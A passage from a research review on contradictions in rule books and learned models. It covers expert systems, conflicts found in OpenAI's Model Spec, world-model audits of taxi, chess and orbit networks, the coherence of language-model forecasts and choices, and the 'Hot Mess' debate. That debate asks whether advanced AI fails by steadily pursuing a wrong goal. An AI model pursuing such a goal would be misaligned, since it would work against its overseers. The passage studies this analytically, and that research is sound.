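| DMS1 | Diagnosing and repairing faults, for Bell Canada | 1,060 | 17 | 1.6 |

The largest system had the lowest rate of problems, though it should have had by far the most problems if they accumulated in proportion to the number of pairs of rules. But the systems differed in purpose, authors and programming language, and only some of the problems were conflicts, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

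Two rules in DISPLAN contradicted each other in a way that was easy to miss. One rule set "going home" to "no" for homeless patients. Another set every home-assessment category to "irrelevant" for them. "Going home" was one of those categories, so the system could give it two incompatible values. Each rule looks sensible alone, and the conflict only shows when both are checked against the list of categories, which is stored elsewhere.

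The best-known example of a growing rule base is XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computer systems. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that it grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, with about half the rules changing every year. A rule base of that size contains about 19 million pairs of rules. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it became so difficult to change that the company developed a new programming language for its successor.

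Contradictions might have contributed to that difficulty, but so might the work of finding every rule that a new product affected. To learn whether contradictions accumulated, someone would have had to run the same checker on XCON each year and count the genuine conflicts.

Rules can pass a checker and still be wrong. In one study that Preece reviews, researchers deliberately put errors into a system of 41 rules. A simple checker found 19% to 38% of the errors, depending on the stage of development at which the researchers added them. People who ran test cases found 54% to 92%. The comparison favored the people, because the checker could only compare pairs of rules and the system was small enough to test completely.

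Another study inserted errors into a 207-rule system for diagnosing aerospace faults and tested how well three tools found them. One checked for conflict and redundancy, one checked for missing rules, and one generated test cases. Together they found at least 61% of the errors in each version of the system. Less than 29% of the detected errors were found by more than one tool, so each tool caught many errors that the others missed.

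### Conflicts in the rules for AI models

Companies that develop AI models now write long rule books for them in ordinary English, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched the August 2026 version of the Model Spec for pairs of rules that no response could satisfy together.

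Xie and colleagues kept the document's rules in English and used a language model, Claude Opus 5, to compare them, because translating the rules into formal logic would have lost distinctions such as the one between "must" and "should". They counted two rules as inconsistent only if the rules had the same authority, some possible situation triggered both, and no response could satisfy both, even given the document's examples and exceptions.

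The Model Spec has five levels of authority, and rules at a higher level override those at a lower one, which prevents many contradictions. The researchers extracted 405 rules, which make 81,810 pairs, but only 27,589 are within a single level. Rules in the other two thirds of pairs can still conflict, but the ranking determines which one applies.

Checking every pair of rules would have been expensive, so the researchers sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups of 5 to 26. For each conflict it reported, Claude had to describe a concrete situation and explain why no response would satisfy both rules and why the rest of the document did not resolve the problem. Five passes produced 13 candidate conflicts. Two reviewers examined each one and accepted five.

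In one of the five cases, a developer asks a model to translate the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for a program that will process the output automatically. Under one rule, the model should translate without comment, but under another it should point out false premises. In another case, a user asks for a fictional monologue arguing that slavery should be legal. One rule calls for a clear statement that such violations of human rights are wrong, but under another, the model should not impose its own point of view on creative work.

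Two of the accepted cases are weaker. In one, a user wants comments added to faulty code and asks for only the code in return. Fixing the fault would change something the user didn't ask the model to change, but leaving it would mean the code doesn't run. However, the second rule requires only that code "typically" be executable, so an exception doesn't make it false, just as an exception doesn't make it false that a magistrate usually releases one group of defendants.

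In the other weak case, a mother who has put her child at risk asks the model to say she is not a bad mother. One rule allows the model to be polite to avoid worsening certain concerns about self-image, and another forbids flattery. Even if the first rule covers this request, a model that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule, because the first only permits politeness.

The results depended heavily on the search method. When the researchers gave a language model the whole document and asked for inconsistencies, it returned 9 in one version of the test and 16 in another, none of them genuine. It often missed an exception close to the rules it was comparing. When they kept the topic groups but did not require the three-part justification, they got 221 candidates, three of them genuine.

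Searching one section at a time found only one genuine inconsistency, between two rules in the same section. This search could not find the conflict over faulty code, which involves rules from different sections. Anyone writing a long rule book faces the same difficulty as the agencies that set fines, because each part can look sensible when read alone.

Five conflicts among 27,589 pairs is about one in 5,500. At the 0.1% rate in the earlier pair-counting example, there would have been about 28. The true number may be higher than five, because the search did not cover conflicts among three or more rules and still needed its fifth and final pass to find all 13 candidates. Conflicts still seem rare among the pairs, but even rare conflicts can matter when a model answers very many requests.

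OpenAI's developers responded positively and began discussing the five cases internally. Xie and colleagues point out that other researchers usually treat a specification as correct and check whether models follow it. Such tests don't validate the specification itself.

### Looking for conflicts through behaviour

An auditor can also search for faults in a specification by observing how models behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another. They gave the scenarios to twelve leading language models and looked for the scenarios that produced the most disagreement.

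In these scenarios, models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as usual. A contradiction could explain this, because a model given two incompatible rules has to break one. Zhang and colleagues found contradictions between principles, but they also found ambiguous wording and rules too vague to distinguish better responses from worse ones. Disagreement is therefore a good way to choose passages to examine, but it doesn't show what is wrong with them.

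Xie and colleagues add that models can disagree because of differences in training or ability, even when the specification is clear. A company may also have trained a model on an older version of the document. If every model resolves a contradiction in the same way, comparing their behaviour won't reveal it, just as ONCOCIN could have recommended a stable dose while two of its rules conflicted. Reading the text can uncover such cases, but behavioural tests can help identify which conflicts come up in practice.

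### Whether feedback would have made a difference

None of these researchers randomly assigned people or institutions to receive feedback. Underwriters differ from fire commanders in many ways besides feedback, including how predictable their work is. The conflicts among fines and in the Model Spec could also plausibly have arisen because people wrote or reviewed the rules separately, regardless of feedback.

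The expert systems are some evidence that ordinary validation leaves contradictions behind. The developers of the systems that COVER checked had already tested them on many cases and delivered them to users, yet COVER found genuine faults in each one. But nobody had counted the faults before the developers' testing, so that testing may have removed many others.

A better test would give several teams of editors copies of the same draft rule book. Researchers could randomly choose which teams learn how the rules performed on real cases, give the other teams equal time without that information, and run the same checker on every finished version.

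Even that experiment would concern written rules, which differ from learned ones. People who write a rule book can read it through and try to make it consistent, though they can also introduce conflicts by filing a rule in the wrong place. Someone who has learned a heuristic from experience may be unable to state it, in which case an auditor must infer it from the person's answers. If those answers contradict each other, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the person has two conflicting rules or applies one rule unreliably.

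## Networks trained on tasks whose rules are known

Researchers can distinguish conflicting rules from one good rule applied unreliably more easily in small neural networks than in people. They can train a network on a task whose true rules they know exactly, choose its training data, and then examine or alter its internal workings.

### An impossible map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route was a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The networks learned to predict the next turn without ever seeing a map.

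The networks did extremely well by the usual measures. The turn they rated most likely was legal almost 100% of the time. A network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

But legal moves can be easy to make. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

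The researchers therefore tested, in effect, whether the networks were consistent. If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. A network that accepts a continuation after only one of them is wrong about one of them. The network trained on shortest routes passed 10% of the time, and one trained on random walks through the streets passed 50% of the time. The researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave each turn a probability above 1%, so some failures could come from probabilities that differed only slightly but fell on opposite sides of that threshold.

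Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their program added a false street only when a route required one. Even so, the map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the map from those routes was much closer to the real one.

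Detours also led the networks to produce more invalid routes. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. For the random-walk network, 74% of routes were still valid with 75% of turns replaced.

### A good map and a lost taxi

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a largely correct map inside the random-walk network. Each intersection had its own pattern of internal activity, and for 99.6% of intersections the researchers could recognise the pattern at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network used these patterns, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with that of another intersection near the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then produced the correct turn for the new intersection more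 than half the time.

The network had learned most of the streets too. When the researchers activated the pattern for one corner and fed in a turn, the pattern for the correct next corner grew the most for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%.

The illegal turns arose because the network packs its patterns for thousands of intersections into a small part of its internal space. The patterns overlap, so activating one partly activates others. If the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for a different intersection can become the strongest, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Many of these confusions don't cause an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

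The signal was weakest in situations that training rarely covered. In the map-drawing test, 5.4% of positions came after at least 60 moves and had at least 20 left, compared with 0.1% in training.

Failures on the same-corner test had a similar cause. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed. In all 146, the network had placed the taxi at the correct corner after both routes, and the errors arose later in its processing. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the score on this test rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

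The network's answers are inconsistent, mostly because it misapplies a good map. A consistency check on the answers alone would find the contradictions but not their cause. Vafa and colleagues' comparison with random errors couldn't reveal the cause either, because the network's errors are concentrated in unfamiliar situations rather than random.

### What the training routes covered

The networks trained on shortest routes had a more basic problem. The table gives results for the four networks that Beckmann and colleagues compared. The street figures come from a different test from the one above. In the detour test, the researchers forced the taxi to take the least likely legal turn three quarters of the time, until it had just enough moves left to reach its destination.

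| Training routes | Network size (parameters) | Intersections recognised | Streets recovered | Same-corner score | Detour test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 89 million | 13% | 24% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Shortest routes after randomly altering street lengths | 1.5 billion | 17% | 12% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 1.5 billion | 99.6% | 89% | 0.52 | 63% |
| Random walks | 88 million | 99.7% | 82% | 0.52 | 78% |

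Network size does not explain these differences, since the small random-walk network did about as well as the large one. The amount of data might explain some of them, because Vafa and colleagues used 91 million random walks but only 2.9 million shortest routes. However, the second network in the table learned from 31 million routes and its map was no better than the first network's, so the kind of route probably matters more than the number.

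Shortest routes leave out legal turns that would lengthen the trip, so training only on them doesn't distinguish illegal turns from unhelpful ones. This is case C in Hogarth and colleagues' scheme, where the learning setting covers only part of the target setting. The shortest-route network passed its tests on ordinary trips, but those tests could not validate it for detours.

These experiments are better evidence about validation than the audits of experts, because the researchers chose what each network learned from. Training gives a network feedback by correcting each prediction against a real route. Networks trained on random walks also got feedback on wrong turns and what follows them, and their outputs contradicted each other less.

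Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. A network trained on championship games failed most checks on openings that led to the same board, and it broke down as soon as the researchers introduced detours. Another network, trained on artificially generated games, did well on the checks and played almost perfectly despite detours.

Changing the training method can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks trained to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. When Beckmann and colleagues trained a small network this way on random walks, they recovered 95% of streets instead of 82%, and the same-corner score rose from 0.52 to 0.56. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training networks to predict several turns at once also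 improves the same-corner score.

### Chess networks that seem to know the rules

More varied training does not always produce better results. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks to predict chess moves, using six collections of games and four training methods. Some collections held games between people or chess programs, and others held random legal moves. The networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on new games of the same kind.

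The researchers then played against each network, always choosing the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. Every network made illegal moves in some games. With the standard training method, the network trained on 10 million random games did so in 97% of games, and the one trained on 16 million human games did so in fewer than 40%.

The second network looked better partly because its games began with openings from its own training data. When the researchers started it from random positions instead, its failure rate rose to 67% after 20 random moves and 86% after 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network's sensible moves tend to bring games back towards familiar positions. Its failure rate still stayed below that of the network trained on random games, so training on random data gave no advantage here, unlike in the taxi experiments.

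More data of the same kind helped. Against an opponent who moved at random, networks trained on 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games made an illegal move in 95%, 85% and 67% of games, respectively.

An illegal move does not by itself show that a network's own rules conflict. But Balogh and Jelasity also trained a simple program to read the positions of the pieces from each network's internal activity. In one set of attacks on the human-game network, about 80% of the illegal moves were illegal on the board that this program read out. In those cases, the network's internal activity contained information that ruled out the move it played. The chess networks seem to have made little use of this information about the board, unlike the taxi network, which used its map to choose turns.

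### A different law of gravity for each sample

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a network that may not have learned a general rule. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences to predict the positions of planets. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions.

By Newton's law, the gravitational force between a planet and its star is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One depended only on *m*₁ and another only on *m*₂. When they used predictions from a comparison model that received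 the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law every time.

The five formulas can't all be the law of gravity, but they summarize the network's predictions, and the researchers did not find them inside the network. If the predictions are poor, a search for a simple formula could give a different result for each sample even if the network does the same calculation throughout. The comparison model doesn't rule this out, because its predictions were accurate. A better control would apply the search to a single rule that is wrong but fixed.

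The comparison model also had the advantage of receiving the masses, while the network received only positions. A planet's own mass has little effect on its orbit and shows up mainly in how far it pulls its star. Jupiter moves the Sun by about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the network received positions in increments almost three times that size. The network may therefore have lacked the information to work out the force.

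Vafa and colleagues have more direct evidence from Othello. They took networks that had learned to predict moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict moves, but not enough to answer other questions about it. As with people who choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, rules that work for one task can be inconsistent with each other when applied to a new one.

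Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got better results on planetary orbits by building three assumptions into the network and its training, without using a wider range of orbits. When they had the network predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise to the earlier positions it learned from, it learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. A network given a long stretch of an orbit can fit a curve to it, but one given only the last few positions has to work out how the motion is changing.

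### Arithmetic with many small rules

A network may contain many separate heuristics that do not conflict. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how language models did simple arithmetic, mainly using Llama 3 8B. They found that the model combined many narrow rules, each carried out by individual neurons (the small units that make up a network), rather than following a general method like the one children learn at school. When the model calculates 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

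An invented example shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose one rule gives a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 165, and a third to every number ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, gets three points. The rules favour different sets of numbers, but they don't contradict each other, because each only adds points to some numbers and none excludes any.

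To confirm that the model relied on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums covered by that rule fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The model often still got these sums right because other rules also supported the correct answer.

The model's rules mostly seem to handle different parts of the task. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more rules applied on average to the sums the model got wrong, the opposite of what we would expect if it failed because it had no rule for them. The rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer in those cases. But this measure leaves out their support for the wrong answer the model gave, so conflicts between rules could still explain some failures.

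Conflicts are more likely between different operations. For each of the four basic operations, about 45% of the important neurons were important only for that operation. A model that subtracts with one set of rules and adds with another could answer 158 for 226 − 68 but 225 for 158 + 68. A tester could look for such cases by asking the model to reverse each of its calculations.

### A chess engine and its reflections

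Fluri and colleagues audited Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself. Their results seem at first to be strong evidence that unfamiliar situations cause contradictions. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing that matters, so the rating should stay the same. Swapping the colours of the pieces and turning the board round to match should also leave it unchanged, with or without pawns.

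Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 random pawnless boards, which are rare in real games, and took 400,000 positions from games between strong players. They also tested Stockfish, another engine, with both a learned and a hand-written method of rating positions. The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than 0.05. The figures come from the revised version of the paper. Because the two engines use the scale differently, only comparisons within a column are reliable.

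| Change to the position | Type of position | Leela | Stockfish, learned ratings | Stockfish, hand-written ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | Random, no pawns | 20.2% | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| Swap the colours | Ordinary | 0.4% | 25.0% | 16.4% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | Ordinary | 19.5% | 25.6% | 17.0% |
| Play the only legal move | Ordinary | 6.3% | 11.1% | 15.6% |

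Leela was inconsistent 50 times as often on the unfamiliar boards as on the ordinary positions with swapped colours, but this gap could have several other explanations.

The first test gave Leela more chances to fail, because the researchers tried seven rotations and reflections of each board and recorded the largest difference, but swapped the colours only once. If they compared each version with the original, the average failure rate per version must have been at least 20.2%/7, or 2.9%. That is still about seven times the rate for swapped colours.

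The way Leela represents the board probably explains much of the rest. According to a discussion on the engine's forum, *Input planes for neural network* (2020), the program switches the board when Black is to move, so that its networks always receive the position from White's side. A position and its colour-swapped twin therefore produce almost identical inputs. The network's consistency on this check comes largely from this design and is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary positions.

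Leela was also inconsistent on ordinary positions under a different check. After it played its recommended move, its rating changed by more than 0.05 almost as often as on the unfamiliar boards. Stockfish's ratings were hand-written, not learned from games, but its failure rates also varied greatly between checks and were lowest on the boards without pawns.

Examining more positions can also remove many of an engine's contradictions without any new training. When the researchers cut the number of positions that Stockfish examined from about 4.1 million to 81,000, the failure rate of its hand-written ratings on boards without pawns rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. For Leela, the failure rate after its recommended move fell from 54% when it examined one position to 6.5% when it examined 3,200.

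The revised paper also lowers the figure given earlier for the algorithm that searched for worse cases, from 40 times as many failures as random sampling to at most nine times as many. The algorithm found more large failures than random sampling did, but fewer small ones. Ratings differed by more than 0.75 on 0.09% of the algorithm's boards and 0.01% of random boards. They differed by more than 0.05 on about 9% of the algorithm's boards and 15% of random boards.

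The audit shows that a very strong chess program can be inconsistent, but is weak evidence that gaps in training are the cause. A fairer test would apply the same change to familiar and unfamiliar boards, with the same amount of search. Reflecting the board left to right would work for both, because it makes no difference to ordinary positions once neither side can castle.

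## Audits of language models' forecasts and preferences

A language model will answer almost any question, whereas networks trained on taxi routes or chess games can answer only one kind. An auditor can therefore ask one language model for thousands of forecasts and choices and check whether they are consistent with each other. However, the auditor rarely knows what data the model was trained on.

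### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested the stock forecasts of 15 language models with 365,100 queries. They picked 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 cases. In each query of the basic test, they showed a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, then asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a particular range or combination of ranges.

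The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's forecasts, with total payouts limited to $1, varied about a hundredfold between models. It averaged 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. In the average case, making Mistral's answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by 20 percentage points. Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1 cents in 48 of the 100 cases, far more cases than rounding could explain.

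Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. But next-day returns are so hard to predict that there was little room for larger differences. If returns followed a normal curve with the same spread as in the previous 60 days, even a forecaster who knew the curve would expect a score of about 0.205.

The models with more coherent forecasts were usually also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Memorization could account for some of this, because several models were trained on text written after the forecast dates, and memorized outcomes would make forecasts both accurate and coherent. However, the queries didn't name the companies, which would have made memorized outcomes hard to reproduce.

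Instability explains little of the incoherence, at least in GPT-OSS-120B. When the researchers asked it every question five times, 95% of its answers were the same each time, and averaging the five answers reduced the guaranteed profit only slightly.

### What makes forecasts less coherent

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B for all their further experiments. One tested whether the model was less coherent when questions depended on one another. Since adding questions can only raise the score, they compared sets of the same size, with eight questions each. In some sets, four questions about joint outcomes covered every way that a single event could happen. For example, each of the four might combine a sharp fall in stock A with a different one of the four ranges for stock B's return. Those four probabilities must add up to the probability that stock A falls sharply. In the other sets, the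 four joint questions concerned different events, so no such sum applied.

The guaranteed profit was 0.1 cents higher on average in the sets with the extra sum. In a similar test with one stock over two days, it was 0.2 cents higher, about as much as the model's whole score in the basic test.

Irrelevant details had a larger effect. Adding a short note from the person asking for the forecast significantly increased incoherence, even when the note said only that the person had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from notes saying that the person felt optimistic or that their gut feeling was a probability of around 70%.

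The second note could cause contradictions because it came with every question, including opposite ones. A model that moves towards 70% both for a sharp fall and for no sharp fall will give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Unlike the shoppers who priced wine after seeing an arbitrary number, the model could not keep its later answers consistent with its first, because each question came in a fresh session.

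Telling the model to count how many past returns fell in each range, start from those proportions, and then adjust them using its judgment also made it much less coherent than it was without the instruction. The proportions alone would have been coherent. The model was more coherent when the researchers gave it the finished counts. Perhaps it made different counting errors or adjustments in different sessions.

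Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, forecasts whose accuracy nobody can check yet. The guaranteed profit rose to between 0.7 and 0.8 cents, more than three times the basic figure. But these questions also had longer and more complicated wording, so the distance in time may not have caused the increase.

### Separate conversations and shared ones

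Models contradict themselves much less when they can see their earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three models on questions about future events, such as whether a film would get a rating of at least 95%. They ran paraphrase and implication checks and looked for probabilities that added up to an impossible total.

When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate conversations, they found violations in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and test. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs to keep their answers consistent across conversations.

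Asking several questions together does not always make a model's answers more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B's answers were more coherent when Andrews and Sarkar asked about an event and its opposite together, but less coherent when the two events in a pair had a weaker logical connection.

The relevant setting depends on how people use the model. A researcher who works through a problem in one long conversation may see few contradictions. A company that sends each customer's question to a new session may give two customers incompatible forecasts without either of them knowing.

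### Choices between investments

A choice between a cautious investment and a risky one may have no correct answer, because it depends on taste. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described only by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The study showed pairs in both orders and combined the results to cancel out any preference for one position.

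The models' choices were orderly in most respects. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, every model favoured it. To test transitivity, Buchanan and Foster took groups of three portfolios in which a model's first two choices implied a ranking, and checked whether the third choice agreed. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. They report scores from 0.957 to 1.000, although their table also lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

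The models did worse on two other tests. In one, both options were the same portfolio, yet most models strongly favoured one letter. This preference is harmless here, but it shows how much position could matter when two options are nearly equal.

The other test added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the first two. Investors have no reason to want it, so it shouldn't affect how they compare the other two. But adding it changed the models' odds of choosing one of the original portfolios over the other. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. A model with a strong preference may still keep choosing the same portfolio, because odds of 1,500 to 1 and 100 to 1 lead to nearly the same choices.

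The task probably made it easy for the models to have transitive preferences. A simple formula, in which higher return raises an option's score and higher risk lowers it, explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the preferences of the seven models whose internal scores the researchers could read. Always choosing the option that scores higher on such a formula cannot produce cycles, and the same is true of adding up points for cues.

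### Cities, isotopes, jokes and moral dilemmas

Chawla and colleagues found that language models' choices were less orderly when the options were harder to compare. They asked seven models to choose between every pair of items in each of four 50-item lists. Two lists posed questions with correct answers, namely which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two asked for judgments about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit.

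In one dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. For every model on every list, tests of strong stochastic transitivity ruled out a single ranking with even noise, including when the wording and order of the options were held fixed.

The researchers then tried to explain each model's choices with a mixture of up to five rankings. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which is 1 when one ranking has all the weight and 2 when two share it equally. An asterisk marks fits the researchers flagged as unreliable.

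| Model | City populations | Half-lives | Jokes | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 3.0 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.9 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.8* |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.1 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Average | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

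If the contradictions came mainly from conflicting values, the lists with correct answers should need fewer rankings than the lists without them. Moral dilemmas do need the most rankings on average, but jokes, which also lack correct answers, need the fewest. Which of these two needs more also depends on the model. Gemma 4 needed one ranking for the dilemmas and three for the jokes, while Qwen 3.6 needed about three for the dilemmas and one for the jokes.

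Some of the inconsistency on the factual lists came from particular items whose positions varied widely between a model's rankings. Denver, the 19th largest US city, was third in two of DeepSeek-R1's rankings, which together had 41% of the weight, and 41st in its main ranking. Groups of three cities that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity more than twice as often as the average group.

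A model that gives only one ranking may still know little about the subject. Three models had only one ranking for half-lives, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge may switch between several mistaken rankings, while those with little knowledge settle on a single uninformative one. The models with little knowledge would then look more consistent.

The mixtures usually predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did, but there are reasons to doubt that models switch between rankings. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and list, the best mixture contained only one ranking, although the earlier test had ruled out a single ranking with even noise. Something else, such as noise that varies between pairs, presumably caused those violations. The mixtures also did not account for wording or order, so an apparent ranking might partly reflect how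 a model reacts to one version of the question. In trials on simulated data, the method became less reliable with five rankings, which casts doubt on the highest figures in the table.

### Moral values tested one set at a time

Mixtures of rankings did badly in Wasson and colleagues' test of moral values. The researchers gave five models short descriptions of two wrongs and asked which was worse. The wrongs violated seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and liberty, and came in six levels of severity. The researchers presented each level in two orders, which made 60 sets of choices across the five models.

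Of these, 36 sets (60%) met the weak standard, 13 (22%) met the mixture standard and 8 (13%) met the high-certainty standard. Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' moral choices have only partial and unstable structure. But 60% is far better than chance. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and deciding each pair by coin toss would produce a complete ranking only 0.24% of the time.

The low figure for mixtures need not contradict the results of Chawla and colleagues, who tested whether a mixture of several rankings predicts choices better than a single ranking. A mixture can do so even if it fits imperfectly. Wasson and colleagues tested whether the probabilities met every condition that a mixture implies. They read these probabilities directly from the models instead of estimating them from repeated answers, so sampling error can't explain the failures. Chawla and colleagues also pooled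 different wordings and orders when they fitted their mixtures, which can hide cycles.

In the moral choices, reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok's ranking almost completely reversed. Such reversals are a form of instability. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but its results stayed the same at only three of the six levels of severity.

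The high transitivity scores for investments do not necessarily conflict with these results either. A set of seven principles contains 35 groups of three, and a set with even one cycle fails the weak standard. If 2% of the groups formed cycles independently, about half of all sets would contain at least one. Cycles tend to cluster because they often share a reversed pair, which would lower that figure. But a model could still score well on groups of three and fail many complete sets.

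### Errors that change between attempts

Researchers also use "coherence" to mean something different from agreement among answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

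Bias is the gap between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how far individual answers spread around their average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose three magistrates each read the same file twice and forecast whether the defendant will appear in court. The defendant appears, so the correct answer is 1.

| Two forecasts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
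|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0% |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 36% |
| 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 50% |

The third magistrate has the highest error-incoherence but by far the smallest error, because error-incoherence measures what kind of errors someone makes, not how many.

The measure captures what this report calls instability, because it compares answers to the same question. A model could score 0% and still contradict itself whenever someone asked it two related questions. GPT-OSS-120B comes close to this in the stock forecasts, where its answers rarely changed but a trader could still use them to make a guaranteed profit.

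Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The clearest finding was that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual from those with less. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer attempts.

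A model may reason for longer when it is already unsure, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes erratic errors. Directly raising the amount of reasoning that models could do slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts also reduced it, but this is often impossible when a system acts in the world and can't undo its first attempt.

### Several meanings of coherence

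Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a consistent wrong goal. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this conclusion relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent", while the experiments measure only the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If a model's variance is small but its bias is far smaller, nearly all its error is variance, but this doesn't show that the model lacks stable goals. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer has perfectly coherent errors.

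One co-author accepted part of this criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The co-author also listed meanings of coherence that the paper had not studied, such as how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The revised paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence".

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even the narrower measure is too broad, because it combines at least three kinds of failure that have different causes and need different remedies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested.

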